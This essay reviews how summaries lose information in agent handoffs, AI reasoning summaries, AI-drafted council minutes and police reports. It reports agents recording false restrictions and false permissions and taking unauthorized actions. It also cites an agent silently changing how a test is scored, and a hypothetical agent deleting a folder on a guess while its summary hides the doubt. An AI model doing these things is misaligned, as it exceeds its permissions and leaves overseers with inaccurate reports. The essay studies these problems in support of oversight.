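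Agents also read summaries of their own work. When a long task no longer fits in an agent's memory, the agent writes a handoff summary, and a new instance continues from it. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested whether agents recorded their permissions correctly in these summaries, using artificial office and programming tasks with a known list of what the agent was allowed to do.

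In one set of runs, 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% by gpt-oss-20b stated a restriction that did not exist, while 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively, stated a false permission. Two AI readers confirmed these cases, but they read only summaries that a rule-based program had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. Both models are small, and the rates for leading models could differ.

The false permissions often arose because the summaries left out the kinds of detail that news summaries also leave out. In 18 of the 42 cases, someone had given approval and then withdrawn it. In another 21, the record contained a remark by someone with no authority to approve anything, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval" (a cron job is a scheduled task), and the summary treated it as permission.

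Chu tested whether such sentences mattered by restarting the agents from the same point with the false permission replaced by neutral filler. Unauthorized actions fell in both sets of runs, from 24 to 7 in 120 runs and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. But Chu decided to pool the first set after seeing the results, and no single set showed a significant effect. A planned test of false restrictions found no significant effect either. The evidence that a bad summary changes what the next agent does is therefore only suggestive.

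Changing the prompt had more effect on false restrictions. Replacing the original sentence "Some actions need approval" with a statement of where requirements come from reduced the share of summaries with false restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. Agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people overseeing an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result when they used a display that listed the agent's steps with summaries between them. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

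Another option is to organize the record without rewriting it. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to group pieces of an agent's log or code, keeping the original wording and location of each. Because no language model writes the text, this method can omit evidence but can't turn "probably" into a fact. Eight models then looked for decisions that a user would want to check, such as an agent changing how a test was scored without saying so.

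In 100 real programming sessions, seven of the eight models identified these decisions better from the organized evidence than from the original log. The gains ranged from 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.102 for Claude Sonnet 5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The full record therefore isn't always the best thing to give a reader. But the readers in this test were models, and Sun and colleagues didn't compare their method with a written summary.

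### Reasoning shown as a summary

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A user or an automated monitor can read it for signs that the model was unsure or had noticed a problem, but several companies show only a summary. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, a different model writes the summary of Claude's reasoning, and no setting returns the original. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return the summary only if the developer asks for it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o-series and gpt-5.5 reasoning models also provide only summaries, which it describes as a deliberate safety measure.

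Suppose an agent reasons, "This folder looks like an old backup. I can't confirm that, but I'll delete it to free up space." A summary might read, "Identified an old backup and deleted it to free up space." This keeps the decision and the reason for it, but an overseer who read only the summary wouldn't know that the agent was guessing.

Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. That could be true of the example above, so the claim doesn't settle whether the summaries preserve doubt. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that summarizing may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. This is a reasonable inference from how models treat other texts, but the paper's experiments examined original reasoning, not companies' summaries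 of it.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers tried to predict whether a model's answer was correct. How much the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, helped depended heavily on how capable the reader was and whether it could also see the original question. A single figure for the value of a summary would therefore be misleading.

Companies may have good reasons to withhold a model's full reasoning. Anthropic states that summaries prevent misuse. Even the full text has limits as evidence, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer. But without publishing the reasoning, companies could still count the doubts and reversals in a sample of originals and check how many appear in the summaries. Outside researchers could run the same test on open models, whose full reasoning they can read.

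### Minutes and the recordings behind them

Official minutes usually outlast people's memories of a meeting, and readers often treat them as the definitive account. In Perth, Australia, city staff used Microsoft Copilot to help record budget workshops. They asked to extend its use to several committees because accurate minutes could require "substantial effort" and the city had fewer employees. Councillors rejected the request by one vote (Palmer, 2026, *City of Perth knocks back staff plea to use AI*).

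ICMA, an association of local government managers, warns that an AI summary could oversimplify a nuanced policy debate, but it offers this as an argument rather than a measured result. Related evidence supports the warning. When Ghafouri and Ferrara had a story about a council vote retold repeatedly, the dissenting councilman's objection was among the details most easily lost. However, they tested 100 retellings of a short news article, which is very different from summarizing a two-hour meeting once.

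Human minutes can leave out even more. Many councils keep "action minutes", which record motions and votes but not the discussion. A resident who reads that a motion passed 6–3 learns that three people objected but not why. An AI summary that gave each side one sentence would preserve more of the dissent. A fair test would therefore compare AI minutes with the minutes a council already keeps, and check both against a recording of the meeting.

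Minutes that omit the debate do less harm when the recording remains available. Pleasanton, California, adopted action minutes in 2022 and extended the time it keeps meeting recordings (Beaudin and Kwong, 2026, *Action Minutes for City Council Meetings*). Maryland agencies must store recordings and transcribed notes securely, and these may be subject to release as public records, according to the state Department of Information Technology's *AI Governance Card*.

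Company boards get different advice. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (2026), recommends checking AI-drafted minutes for "omissions, misattributions and loss of context". Once the board has approved the minutes, the firm advises deleting the AI-generated material unless the company has a legal duty to keep it. Deletion protects confidential discussions, but it may also remove the transcript that would have shown a mistake nobody noticed before approval, such as recording a director's "I could support this if the audit is clean" as support. A private board may accept that risk, but a council has less reason to, because the public has an interest in what its members said.

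Labels can help readers decide when to check a summary against the record. The Florida League of Cities' *City Spotlights Meetings and Minutes* (2025) advises cities to mark AI-generated summaries, note whether staff have reviewed them, and have people give official approval. A label doesn't show which doubt or objection is missing, so it works best beside a link to the recording.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

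The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains that a police report is often the only written record of an arrest or a crash, and that it can influence whether prosecutors charge someone. Tools such as Axon's Draft One draft the report from an officer's body camera audio, and the officer then edits and signs it.

The main argument for these tools is speed. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), the developers of one system report that officers estimated saving about 22 minutes per report, or 42% of the usual writing time. In a blind comparison of 113 pairs of reports, those written with the system scored significantly higher on two of six measures, including terminology (4.20 against 3.97).

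Independent studies have been less favourable. *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), a randomized trial with 85 participants in one US police department, found that AI did not make report writing faster. Police in Anchorage also found that checking the drafts used up the time saved, according to the digital rights group EFF. These results may not apply to newer tools, but they show why officers' own estimates aren't enough to establish that AI saves time.

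In a more recent experiment, the criminologist Ian Adams and co-authors asked 92 senior officers to rate the quality of 80 reports without knowing which ones involved AI. Twenty were AI-assisted, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes these tools. Overall quality did not differ significantly, but the officers rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). The estimated difference would move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile.

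The accuracy result is weaker than it looks because accuracy was one of six ratings, and its p-value of 0.038 would not be significant after a strict correction for testing all six. All six ratings leaned against AI. If they were independent and equally likely to lean either way, all six would lean the same way about once in 32 tries, but they were not independent because the same people rated the same reports on all six. The reviewers also judged how accurate a report seemed rather than counting its errors against the footage.

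Reviewers in the study approved only about 22% of the reports, whether or not AI had helped write them. Reports written without AI evidently have many faults, so an error in an AI draft doesn't by itself show that an officer working alone would have done better.

A report drafted from audio can't include something an officer saw but didn't mention, such as a weapon, unless the officer adds it later. Adams and co-authors found that reviewers noticed the reports were less complete but approved them at the same rate. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that AI-generated witness statements in a British pilot were harder to read than those written by officers, and that some contained invented content in the first phase.

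These evaluations measured time, readability and judgments of quality, but not whether the drafts keep a witness's "I think". The evidence from medical and scientific texts gives reason to test this. Researchers could record staged interviews with a known number of statements in which the witness expresses doubt, then compare AI drafts with reports by officers who heard the same interviews.

EFF examined records from police agencies that used Draft One and found that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report came from the software and which from the officer. If "I think he had something in his hand" becomes "he had something in his hand" in a report, the recording can show that the doubt is missing, but the original draft is needed to tell whether the software or the officer removed it.
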